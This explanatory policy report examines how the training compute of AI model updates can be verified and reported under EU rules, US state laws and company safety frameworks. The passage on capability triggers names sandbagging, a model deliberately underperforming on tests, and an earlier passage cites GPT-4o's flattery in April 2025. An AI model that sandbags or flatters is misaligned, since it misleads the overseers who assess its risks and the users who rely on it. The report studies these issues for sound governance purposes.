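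If the developer had faked a fifth of the segments, an inspector who re-ran ten at random would find at least one fake about 90% of the time. But a developer who wanted an update to look smaller could leave out one long stretch of training, so that only one segment is false. An inspector who re-ran ten of 200 segments would find it 5% of the time. Inspectors should therefore also re-run any segment in which the weights moved unusually far.

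The chips' logs provide a second check. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, at random times. At the usual 40% utilisation, the continued pre-training would leave about 7,000 snapshots across all the chips, and the small tuning run about 35. An inspector who saw the logs of one chip in a hundred would expect about 70 snapshots from the first and probably none from the second. The number of snapshots is therefore a rough measure of machine time on its own, provided the inspector can match them to the update.

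#### Where updates make this harder

Shavit anticipated that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, he proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the inspector can verify. Even an honestly reported update can't meet that requirement, because it starts from an existing model. The inspector would instead need a chain of transcripts going back to the original run, in which each update's first checkpoint matches a checkpoint in an earlier transcript. Without the chain, the inspector could measure the update compute but not the cumulative compute.

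Reinforcement learning makes training records harder to check in two further ways. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their training data before a run starts, which makes a transcript harder to fake. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces the data during the run. Also, if a developer leaves discarded answers out of the transcript, the inspector's re-run will still succeed, because those answers never affected the weights. Only logs from the chips that generated them would show the missing compute.

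Inspectors would also have to examine more chips to find smaller secret runs. At a company with 100,000 chips, they would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month. For a run of 5.8×10²³ FLOP, the training compute of DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, they would have to examine 13,300 a year.

The developer's running costs come from pausing chips to take snapshots, storing checkpoints and re-running segments. With a common training algorithm, each checkpoint in the example would take up about 2.4 terabytes, so 200 would take up nearly 500 terabytes. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

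### Progress since 2023

Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems. The hardest is to prove that no other plausible transcript leads to the same weights. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, and his version has to withstand a developer who knows the true transcript and can use more compute on a fake than on the original run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests easing this problem by accounting for all of a developer's compute, which limits how much is left for making fakes.

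In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints at the end of each epoch, a full pass through the training data. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will re-run. The developer can't know in advance which segments will be checked, and can delete the checkpoints for the others after the draw. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so a developer would have to publish hashes more than once per epoch to save much storage.

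*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to check whether a signed training record belongs to a finished model. The verifier calculates a compact fingerprint of the final checkpoint and looks for it in the record. If it isn't there, the verifier rejects the claim that the record is of this model's training. That would prevent a developer from presenting a genuine record for the wrong version, which is a risk when several versions share a name.

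The hardware is further from ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on chips as medium in feasibility and one to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG, a proposed tamper-proof processor that would count a chip's FLOP without counting any twice. It could be built on existing security hardware fairly soon, but making it resistant to someone determined to cheat still requires research.

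Developers could do some of this voluntarily now. Shavit suggested that they publish hashes of their training transcripts. The hashes would reveal nothing about the data but would stop developers from changing the record later. None of the announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the cases above includes such a hash.

Even a fully verified transcript cannot show that users are getting the checkpoint it describes, because they know only the model's name. Testing replies could mostly solve this problem. An inspector with access to the verified checkpoint could collect replies from it on the trusted cluster, collect others through the public interface, and run Gao and colleagues' test on the two samples. A match would be good evidence that the compute in the record belongs to the model people are using, though a mismatch might only mean a serving fault.

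## European Union rules on updates and compute notification

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model's cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers estimate the compute themselves, and nobody re-runs part of the training to check. Once a model is past the threshold, the developer can usually update it without notifying anyone again, however much compute the update takes. The main exception is an update that replaces the base model.

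These answers come mostly from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A May 2026 copy of the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists no revised version. (The law firm update Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026. It describes the same rules as the 2025 text, so both dates are probably mistakes.)

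### One pre-training run, one model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its "large pre-training run", which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Anything the same developer, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model after that is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, describes this later development as "never a new model".

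The Commission chose this broad definition because developers often build one model from another, for example by merging weights or by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). This makes it hard to set a boundary between models at any later point.

A model's legal identity therefore depends on its pre-training run, not its name. DeepSeek apparently built V3-0324, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on the original V3's pre-training run, so all five releases would count as one model under three names. The January 2025 version of GPT-4o would be a new model under an old name if OpenAI trained a new base model for it, but the same model if OpenAI only continued pre-training the existing one. OpenAI has not disclosed which it did, so outsiders can't tell how the rule would apply.

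It is unclear whether very long continued pre-training creates a new model. Suppose a developer takes the model from the first section's worked example, which was trained on 1.5×10¹³ tokens, and trains it on another 1.5×10¹³. This is later development of an existing model, but it could also be considered a foundational run on a large amount of data. The Commission sets no upper limit on later development, so on a literal reading, a developer could double a model's training compute and still have the same model.

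### The one-third test for other companies

The rule is different when another company modifies the model without acting for the original developer. That company becomes the modified model's "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for a model, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

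The model in the worked example took 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train. A third of that is 6×10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to training the model on five trillion tokens. Hardly any company trains someone else's model on that much data. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls such cases exceptional.

If another company trained the model with 7×10²⁴ FLOP, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission, although its documentation would only have to cover the modification. If the original developer ran the same training, there would be no new model and no notification. According to Orrick, the working paper already had the one-third threshold, and the Commission clarified in the final guidelines that the threshold does not apply to the original provider.

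The Commission gives two main reasons for the test. It expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, and it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how someone else's modification will affect the model's risks. When the original developer does the training, the first reason applies equally, but the second doesn't, because the developer can assess its own update and is already responsible for the model. Treating the two cases differently therefore makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a model, but it lets the original developer make a very large update without any new report of its compute.

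Secrecy about compute also affects whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. If the company can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that couldn't make such an estimate could become a provider after using about a quarter as much training compute.

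It isn't always obvious who has modified a model. For example, a customer can pay a developer to fine-tune a model on the customer's data without receiving the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the fine-tuning would often count as part of the original developer's model.

### Notifying the Commission

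A developer has to estimate the model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. The European Commission considers this feasible because developers allocate chips to a run in advance. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its lifecycle, because a later update could take the total past the threshold.

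The notification includes the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the developer made the estimate. Because the notification may be due before training starts, the figure can be a forecast. The guidelines do not require the developer to correct it after training.

Suppose the developer in the worked example notifies the Commission of 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP and releases the model. The developer later continues pre-training with another 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 2.04×10²⁵, or 2.0×10²⁵ to two significant figures. It does not have to notify again, because the duty arises when a model meets the threshold and this model had already met it.

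| What the original developer does | Cumulative compute afterwards (FLOP) | New model? | New notification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes the model | 1.8×10²⁵ | No | No |
| Tunes the model and gives it a new name | 1.8×10²⁵ | No | No |
| Continues pre-training | 2.0×10²⁵ | No | No |
| Trains a new base model of the same size on the same amount of data and keeps the name | 1.8×10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

Only the case in the last row leads to a second notification, which would contain the same compute figure as the first. Someone who looked only at names and compute figures could mistake the second for a duplicate.

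Even if the developer sent a new figure after continued pre-training, it would be weak evidence of the update's size. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer reports 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could be between about 1.3×10²⁵ and 2.3×10²⁵, so the 13% increase is well within the permitted error. The total would leave that range only after a third update of the same size.

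A change in how training compute is estimated could also look like a model update. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, a count that includes attention is about 12% higher than the estimate from C ≈ 6PD, although the weights are the same.

An update can require a second notification even if the base model is not new. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is much less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify the Commission again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. An update that made the model much better at programming could well be such a change, even if it took very little compute.

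### What counts as training compute

The general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Included | Need not be included |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
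| Training behind any weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Research that only teaches the developer's staff something, including failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations during training to save memory |

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

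Under these rules, OpenAI's separate tests of adjustments to GPT-4o would not count toward the total if they only helped its staff choose a training procedure. In the earlier example, with ten tests of 10²² FLOP each and a final run of 4×10²² FLOP, only the final run would count.

For DeepSeek's R1, the 41,000 GPU-hours of its own training count toward its training compute, as does all the training behind the V3 weights it started from. Generating non-public samples for fine-tuning would also count, adding at most 5,000 hours. The hours for R1-Zero probably would not count, whether it served as a parent model or as an experiment. At most 46,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours would then be added to V3's total.

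Developers have some choice over whether to treat compute as spent on discarded data or on a failed experiment. In the first section's reinforcement learning example, the model generates 10¹¹ tokens of attempted answers, which takes 4×10²² FLOP. All of that compute counts if the developer trains on the best tenth of the answers, but none of it counts if the developer decides that none are good enough and gives up on the idea. An inspector would find it hard to tell the two cases apart without detailed records.

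These rules all apply to cumulative compute, the measure used to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. This excludes compute used to generate training data, so the same update could have two correct compute figures, depending on whether the model poses systemic risk.

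### Does training after release count?

Recital 111 of the AI Act seems to conflict with the duty to monitor compute over the whole lifecycle. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts to interpret it, but they create no duties. Recital 111 says that cumulative compute includes the compute used to make a model more capable "prior to deployment", such as through pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Read strictly, this would exclude all training after the first release. The total in the worked example would then stay at 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, and monitoring it after release would serve no purpose.

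The stronger way to avoid the conflict is to read the recital's list as incomplete. The recital uses the word "includes", and the threshold rule in the Act itself refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training without any time limit. The European Commission also tells developers to count compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities. A court could still disagree with this reading. Another option is to treat each updated version as having its own deployment, since all the training behind a version takes place before users get it, but this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that all versions belong to one model.

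A second difficulty is that the word "model" covers all the versions. In the earlier example of GPT-4o's rollback, cumulative compute is 3.84×10²⁵ FLOP if it is counted for the weights in use. If it is counted for the model in the Commission's broad sense, it includes the withdrawn April training, which also changed the parameters of "the model", and the total is 3.89×10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures still differ when rounded to one decimal place, as 3.8×10²⁵ and 3.9×10²⁵.

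The lower figure better suits a threshold meant to indicate what a model can do. But the Commission's examples don't cover rollbacks or separate branches, so developers could reasonably report either number.

### Keeping the documentation current

Most updates need no new notification, but the developer must still keep the model's technical documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle. Companies can show that they meet this and other duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of more specific commitments. In its *Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to drawing up model documentation and keeping it current.

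The Code's *Model Documentation Form* lists what this documentation has to contain. It has separate entries for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The table applies the form to the continued pre-training in the worked example. The energy figures are invented and assume that energy use rises in proportion to compute.

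| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.8×10²⁵, then 2.0×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ both times | Not included |
| Training tokens | 1.5×10¹³, then 1.7×10¹³ | 2×10¹³ both times | Not included |
| Training energy (MWh) | 1.5×10⁴, then 1.7×10⁴ | 1.5×10⁴, then 1.7×10⁴ | Not included |
| Parameters | 2.0×10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |

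The AI Office could recognise this update by comparing two editions of the form. A national authority would see no change in the compute or the number of tokens, but it could notice the rise in energy use, because the form reports energy to two significant figures for both authorities. Companies that build on the model would see none of these changes.

Smaller updates would not change the compute figure on the form. The form requires only two significant figures, so the total stays at 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP until the developer has added about 5×10²³ FLOP, roughly 40 times as much as the tuning run in the worked example. A developer can give more significant figures, but has little reason to.

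The form also records the date of its last update, a version number, and the names of all publicly available versions it covers. One form can therefore cover several snapshots with a single compute figure. This is convenient if the snapshots are in a chain and the figure is for the last one, but the figure would be ambiguous if they branch.

Two other fields may be of limited use for tracing updates. In the first, the developer lists any earlier models that it modified to create this one. Under the lifecycle rule, an update isn't a new model, so the developer could enter "N/A" and leave the parent checkpoint unnamed. In the second, the developer gives evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the files or, for an online service, the address of the endpoint. Unlike a hash, which changes whenever the weights change, an endpoint's address can stay the same for years.

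Authorities receive the form only if the AI Office requests it. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities go through the AI Office. The information is confidential, so a journalist or researcher can't get the compute figure this way.

DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, is below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission exempts open-source models below that threshold from the documentation duties if their licences meet certain conditions. If V3's licence meets them, DeepSeek would not have to give the AI Office the documentation form, although it has published more about its training compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has for the models in the earlier sections.

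### New risk assessments

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how signatories should do this.

Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other things. A company could test its model after every 10% increase in compute, which would catch the continued pre-training in the worked example, or it could test every few months, regardless of the size of any update. Each signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in a Safety and Security Framework, the document explaining how it manages risk, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business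 days of confirming the framework.

Signatories must complete a full assessment before they place the model on the market, and again whenever the conditions for updating the Model Report in the Code's Measure 7.6 are met. The Model Report is the document in which a company tells the AI Office how it assessed and reduced a particular model's risks. For a full assessment, signatories can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, much as Google did for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

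Samwald and colleagues also require signatories to reassess the framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if they have good reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a change in propensity, and the training behind it may have been far too small to show up in a compute figure. A trigger based on behaviour could catch a same-name update like this if the developer noticed the change.

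Companies that don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made during a model's lifecycle.

### What the public can see

All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, a developer can list the main data collections and describe its other sources in a narrative. The Commission left the rules on when to update the summary to this template. Like a later knowledge cutoff, a new data source in a revised summary would be public evidence of further training but would not show how much training took place.

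Developers send other documents to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says these include notifications of models with systemic risk, reports of serious incidents, frameworks and Model Reports, but it does not list revised compute figures. After an update, the AI Office could therefore learn the new compute total from a Model Report, if the developer includes it, or by requesting the documentation. The public has no right to either document under the duties described here.

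### Dates and enforcement

The duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Mayer Brown reports no such delay for general-purpose models.

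The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their risk-related duties. The AI Office had previously relied mainly on informal technical discussions. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it planned to continue these after August and use its formal powers when the discussions proved insufficient.

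Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, mainly about recent safety incidents. He also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers calling for stronger enforcement. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Verifying an update's compute would mean checking the training records or the chips, since no one can determine the figure from the model's replies.

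Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline covers GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in all the versions described earlier, if their developers still offer them then. The European Commission applies this transition period to a model's entire lifecycle, so an update released after August 2025 doesn't bring the deadline forward.

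Together with the lifecycle rule, this could also give some newer releases extra time. DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, 19 days after the duties began. But because DeepSeek built it on V3's 2024 base checkpoint, V3.1 would apparently count as an older model with a 2027 deadline. The same could be true of any later release built on an old enough pre-training run, whatever its name.

Some models will be withdrawn before the documentation requirement applies to them. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. Unless someone else continues to offer GPT-4o in the EU, OpenAI may never have to document the compute used for any GPT-4o update.

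## US state laws and company safety policies on updated models

Laws in California, New York and Illinois can require a developer to publish a new report when it updates a very large AI model, but none requires the report to state training compute. The laws also let the developer decide which updates are big enough to need a report, so company policy largely determines what outsiders learn about an update.

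### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines these as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the total as cumulative.

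A same-name update can therefore turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. If every figure in the first section's example of four releases under one name were ten times as large, the third release in a chain would reach 1.02×10²⁶ FLOP and become a frontier model, even if users hardly noticed a difference. The law would never apply if the four releases were separate branches, because all of them would stay at 9.4×10²⁵ FLOP.

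Most of the models in the earlier sections were probably trained with too little compute to meet the state laws' thresholds. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 used about a tenth of that.

The definition is much shorter than the European Commission's guidelines and leaves more open. It gives no estimation method or margin of error. It is also unclear whether a developer must count the compute used to generate answers that are discarded during reinforcement learning. That compute probably counts, since generating the answers is part of reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue otherwise.

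### What the report contains

A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report contains:

- the developer's website and a way to contact the company
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

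A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

The list does not include compute, training tokens or the parent checkpoint. A developer can disclose these voluntarily, but it may redact details from the published version to protect trade secrets. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 notes that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. It only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

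Outsiders cannot tell from the existence of a report whether a model has passed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Developers can meet the reporting duty with a system card or model card, and they already publish these for smaller models. Anthropic wrote one for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took a fraction of that compute to train.

The release date is more useful. If OpenAI had been required to publish a report for each ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, researchers would at least have had an official date for each set of weights.

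The timing rule is also stricter than some past practice. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card 22 days after the model's release, and explained the delay by calling the release experimental. SB 53 exempts giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a public release to millions of app users would be hard to fit into that exemption, even if the company called it experimental.

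### Who decides what is substantial

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large frontier developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The explanation must appear in the developer's frontier AI framework, a published document on how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses the same phrase in its proposal for transparency rules, under which developers would update a system card if they had substantially modified the model.

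One company could use a compute test to decide whether an update needs a report, another could use a capability test, and a third could leave the decision to a committee. The same update could therefore need a report at one company but not at another. A company can also change its test. If this materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Despite this freedom, a company must follow the framework it has published and can face a civil penalty if it doesn't. A precise test is therefore riskier for a developer than a vague one. If a company promised a report after every 5% increase in compute, anyone who could see its training records could easily catch it breaking that promise.

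Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't need a framework, so outsiders might not know what test they use. Such companies could well exist, because 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at the $2 an hour and 40% utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, and a well-funded start-up could pay that even with little revenue.

The compute threshold may change. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A compute threshold lets developers tell easily in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

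### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment added the transparency report, which mirrors California's. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also has the same compute definition as California's law and, like that law, does not define "substantially modified".

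Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, confirms that this law doesn't define a substantial modification either.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
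| Which modifications need a report | "Substantially modified", undefined | Same | Same |
| What the developer publishes | Transparency report | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Compute figure in the report | No | No | No |
| Separate disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The disclosure statements identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but don't include compute. In both New York and Illinois, however, the state office that receives the statements can require other information in them, and the company must renew its statement whenever the information in it changes materially. If New York's office required cumulative training compute, the developer would have to file a new figure after a large enough update. The office also has a general power to consider further reporting requirements for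 safety and transparency. New York's law therefore offers the clearest route of the three to compute reporting without a new statute.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

#### Audits in Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the annual audit sets Illinois apart. An independent auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, and gets access to all materials reasonably needed for this, including unredacted documents. The auditor could therefore check a year's updates against the developer's own test and find any that should have had a report. If the test used compute, the auditor would have good grounds to ask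 for training records.

The public would see less, because the developer publishes the audit report with redactions and the law does not require the auditor to give any compute figures.

The Illinois act is unclear about when transparency reports must begin. It applies the date of 1 January 2028 only to the framework and the audit, so on a literal reading reports are due a year earlier. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the start of reporting at 1 January 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read the same way. The later date has some support, because the literal reading would require reports before developers must have an Illinois framework explaining which modifications are substantial, though most developers concerned will already have a framework for California.

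#### Updates by another company

A company that tunes someone else's frontier model has a frontier model too, because the training compute that counts towards the threshold includes the original run. California and New York do not treat every such company as a frontier developer, because their definition requires that the company itself "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. Illinois's definition omits these words. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and it is unclear whether the original developer's compute counts towards meeting them.

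An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a fine-tuning threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That is 30% of the bill's 10²⁶ threshold for the original model, close to the one-third test that the European Commission later chose. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### How company triggers changed

The first company policies used compute to decide when a model needed new tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new round of evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set its trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute.

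In raw FLOP, these are very large steps. The developer in the first section's worked example would have to continue pre-training eight times, using 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP each time, to more than double the model's compute. It would take more than 1,500 updates the size of the small tuning run.

But the companies counted effective compute, which a developer can measure only by testing the model. So these triggers already depended partly on observed capability, even though they were expressed as multiples of compute.

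Current policies mostly drop the multiples. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. In effect, the framework covers an incremental update that raises capability by an unexpectedly large amount.

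Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind similarly assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, then assesses later versions if they bring meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This fits Google's practice in May 2025, when it repeated only some of its tests for the updated Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced part of its old procedure with a system built around Risk Reports. The company publishes these reports every few months, and they cover its models together. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. It can leave other updates until the next report, however much compute they took.

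State law has made some of these promises enforceable. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53, so this document has to explain which modifications are substantial. OpenAI (2026) says that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A trigger that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is probably still voluntary.

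New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as not following its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum fines.

### Compute or capability?

One argument for capability triggers is that an update's size only weakly predicts its effect. DeepSeek made V3 much better at mathematical reasoning using about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3 itself had taken. A trigger set at twice the compute would have missed this update, and any compute trigger low enough to catch it would also catch updates that change little. Companies now release some updates a few weeks apart, and running a full round of weapons-related tests for each change in tone would waste the time of the few people able to run them.

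A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly shows how a legislature could write such a rule. Its duties would not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the capabilities or risks of the new model and those of one it had already evaluated. A developer that tested less would foresee fewer differences, so it would qualify for this exemption more easily unless the law also set a minimum amount of testing.

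The main weakness of capability triggers is that a developer has to test an update to find out whether it needs testing. The developer can start with cheap automated tests, and OpenAI wanted its testing to keep pace with faster model updates, according to The Decoder. But the developer chooses those tests, runs them and decides which gains are material. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't detail the capability evaluations, so an outsider can read the thresholds without knowing how OpenAI measures whether a model has reached them.

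Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. A poor prompt can hide an ability. For example, better prompting greatly improved Claude's computer-use scores. A model might even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and capability triggers are least reliable when this happens. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging under "Research Categories", which are risks that are poorly understood or lack good evaluation methods.

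A developer that reserves 20,000 chips for a month knows roughly how much compute it will use before it knows what the model will be able to do. An authority can therefore ask for safeguards in advance, whereas a capability test requires a model. The compute figure also doesn't depend on which benchmark the company prefers, and an inspector with training records and chip logs can check it.

A member of the public can test a released model on a coding benchmark but can't work out its training compute from its replies. Governments can verify compute triggers only if they demand the training records, and the three state laws don't require developers to provide them.

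Both kinds of trigger need a fixed baseline. If ten successive updates each raise a coding score by two points, none looks material compared with the version before it, even though the total gain is 20 points. Ten updates that each add 13% more compute would each stay below a twofold compute trigger but together more than double the total. A developer can avoid this by comparing every update with the last version it fully assessed, and by counting withdrawn updates only if the current weights inherit their training.

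### A small update with a large effect

Suppose a developer trained a model with 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it a frontier model in all three states. The developer then adds 1.2×10²³ FLOP of post-training, an increase of 0.07%, and keeps the model's name. The model now solves 65% of a set of hard programming problems, up from 50%. By the developer's own curves, reaching that score with the old methods would have taken three times the compute.

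| Test | Result for this update |
|---|---|
| SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, 3×10²⁵ operations | Not reached; the update is 250 times too small |
| OpenAI's 2023 trigger, twofold effective compute | Reached |
| Anthropic's 2024 trigger, fourfold | Not reached |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 trigger, sixfold | Not reached |
| Capability tests in current company policies | Probably reached |
| "Substantially modified" under state law | Depends on the developer's framework |

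The three early company triggers produce different results even though all of them use effective compute. If the developer measured effective compute only on the pre-trained model, none of the three would be reached, because the base model hasn't changed. Any rule based on months of fine-tuning could still be reached.

OpenAI's current framework tracks three categories of capability, and coding is not one of them, so a coding gain isn't decisive in itself. But a model that codes better may also be better at finding security holes and at AI research, which two of the categories cover. The developer would therefore have good reason to repeat the cybersecurity and AI research tests, and could reasonably skip the biological ones. If the model was already above the High threshold for cybersecurity and remains below Critical, the new results might not change its safeguards.

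Capability triggers work better than compute triggers for updates this small. A compute trigger low enough to catch a 0.07% update would catch practically every update, so the developer would have to run full assessments even for minor changes, such as how the model uses emoji.

The result changes if the developer instead trains a new base model with the same compute and gets the same coding score. The update would easily reach a trigger based on update compute, because it took as much computation as the original run. It would not reach a trigger based on the coding score, or one based on cumulative compute, since the total is still 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP. Yet almost everything learned about the old weights would need checking again, including for faults that no one had thought to test for. A rule requiring a full assessment of any new base model would cover this case, but no one else could tell that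 it applied unless the developer disclosed the model's lineage.
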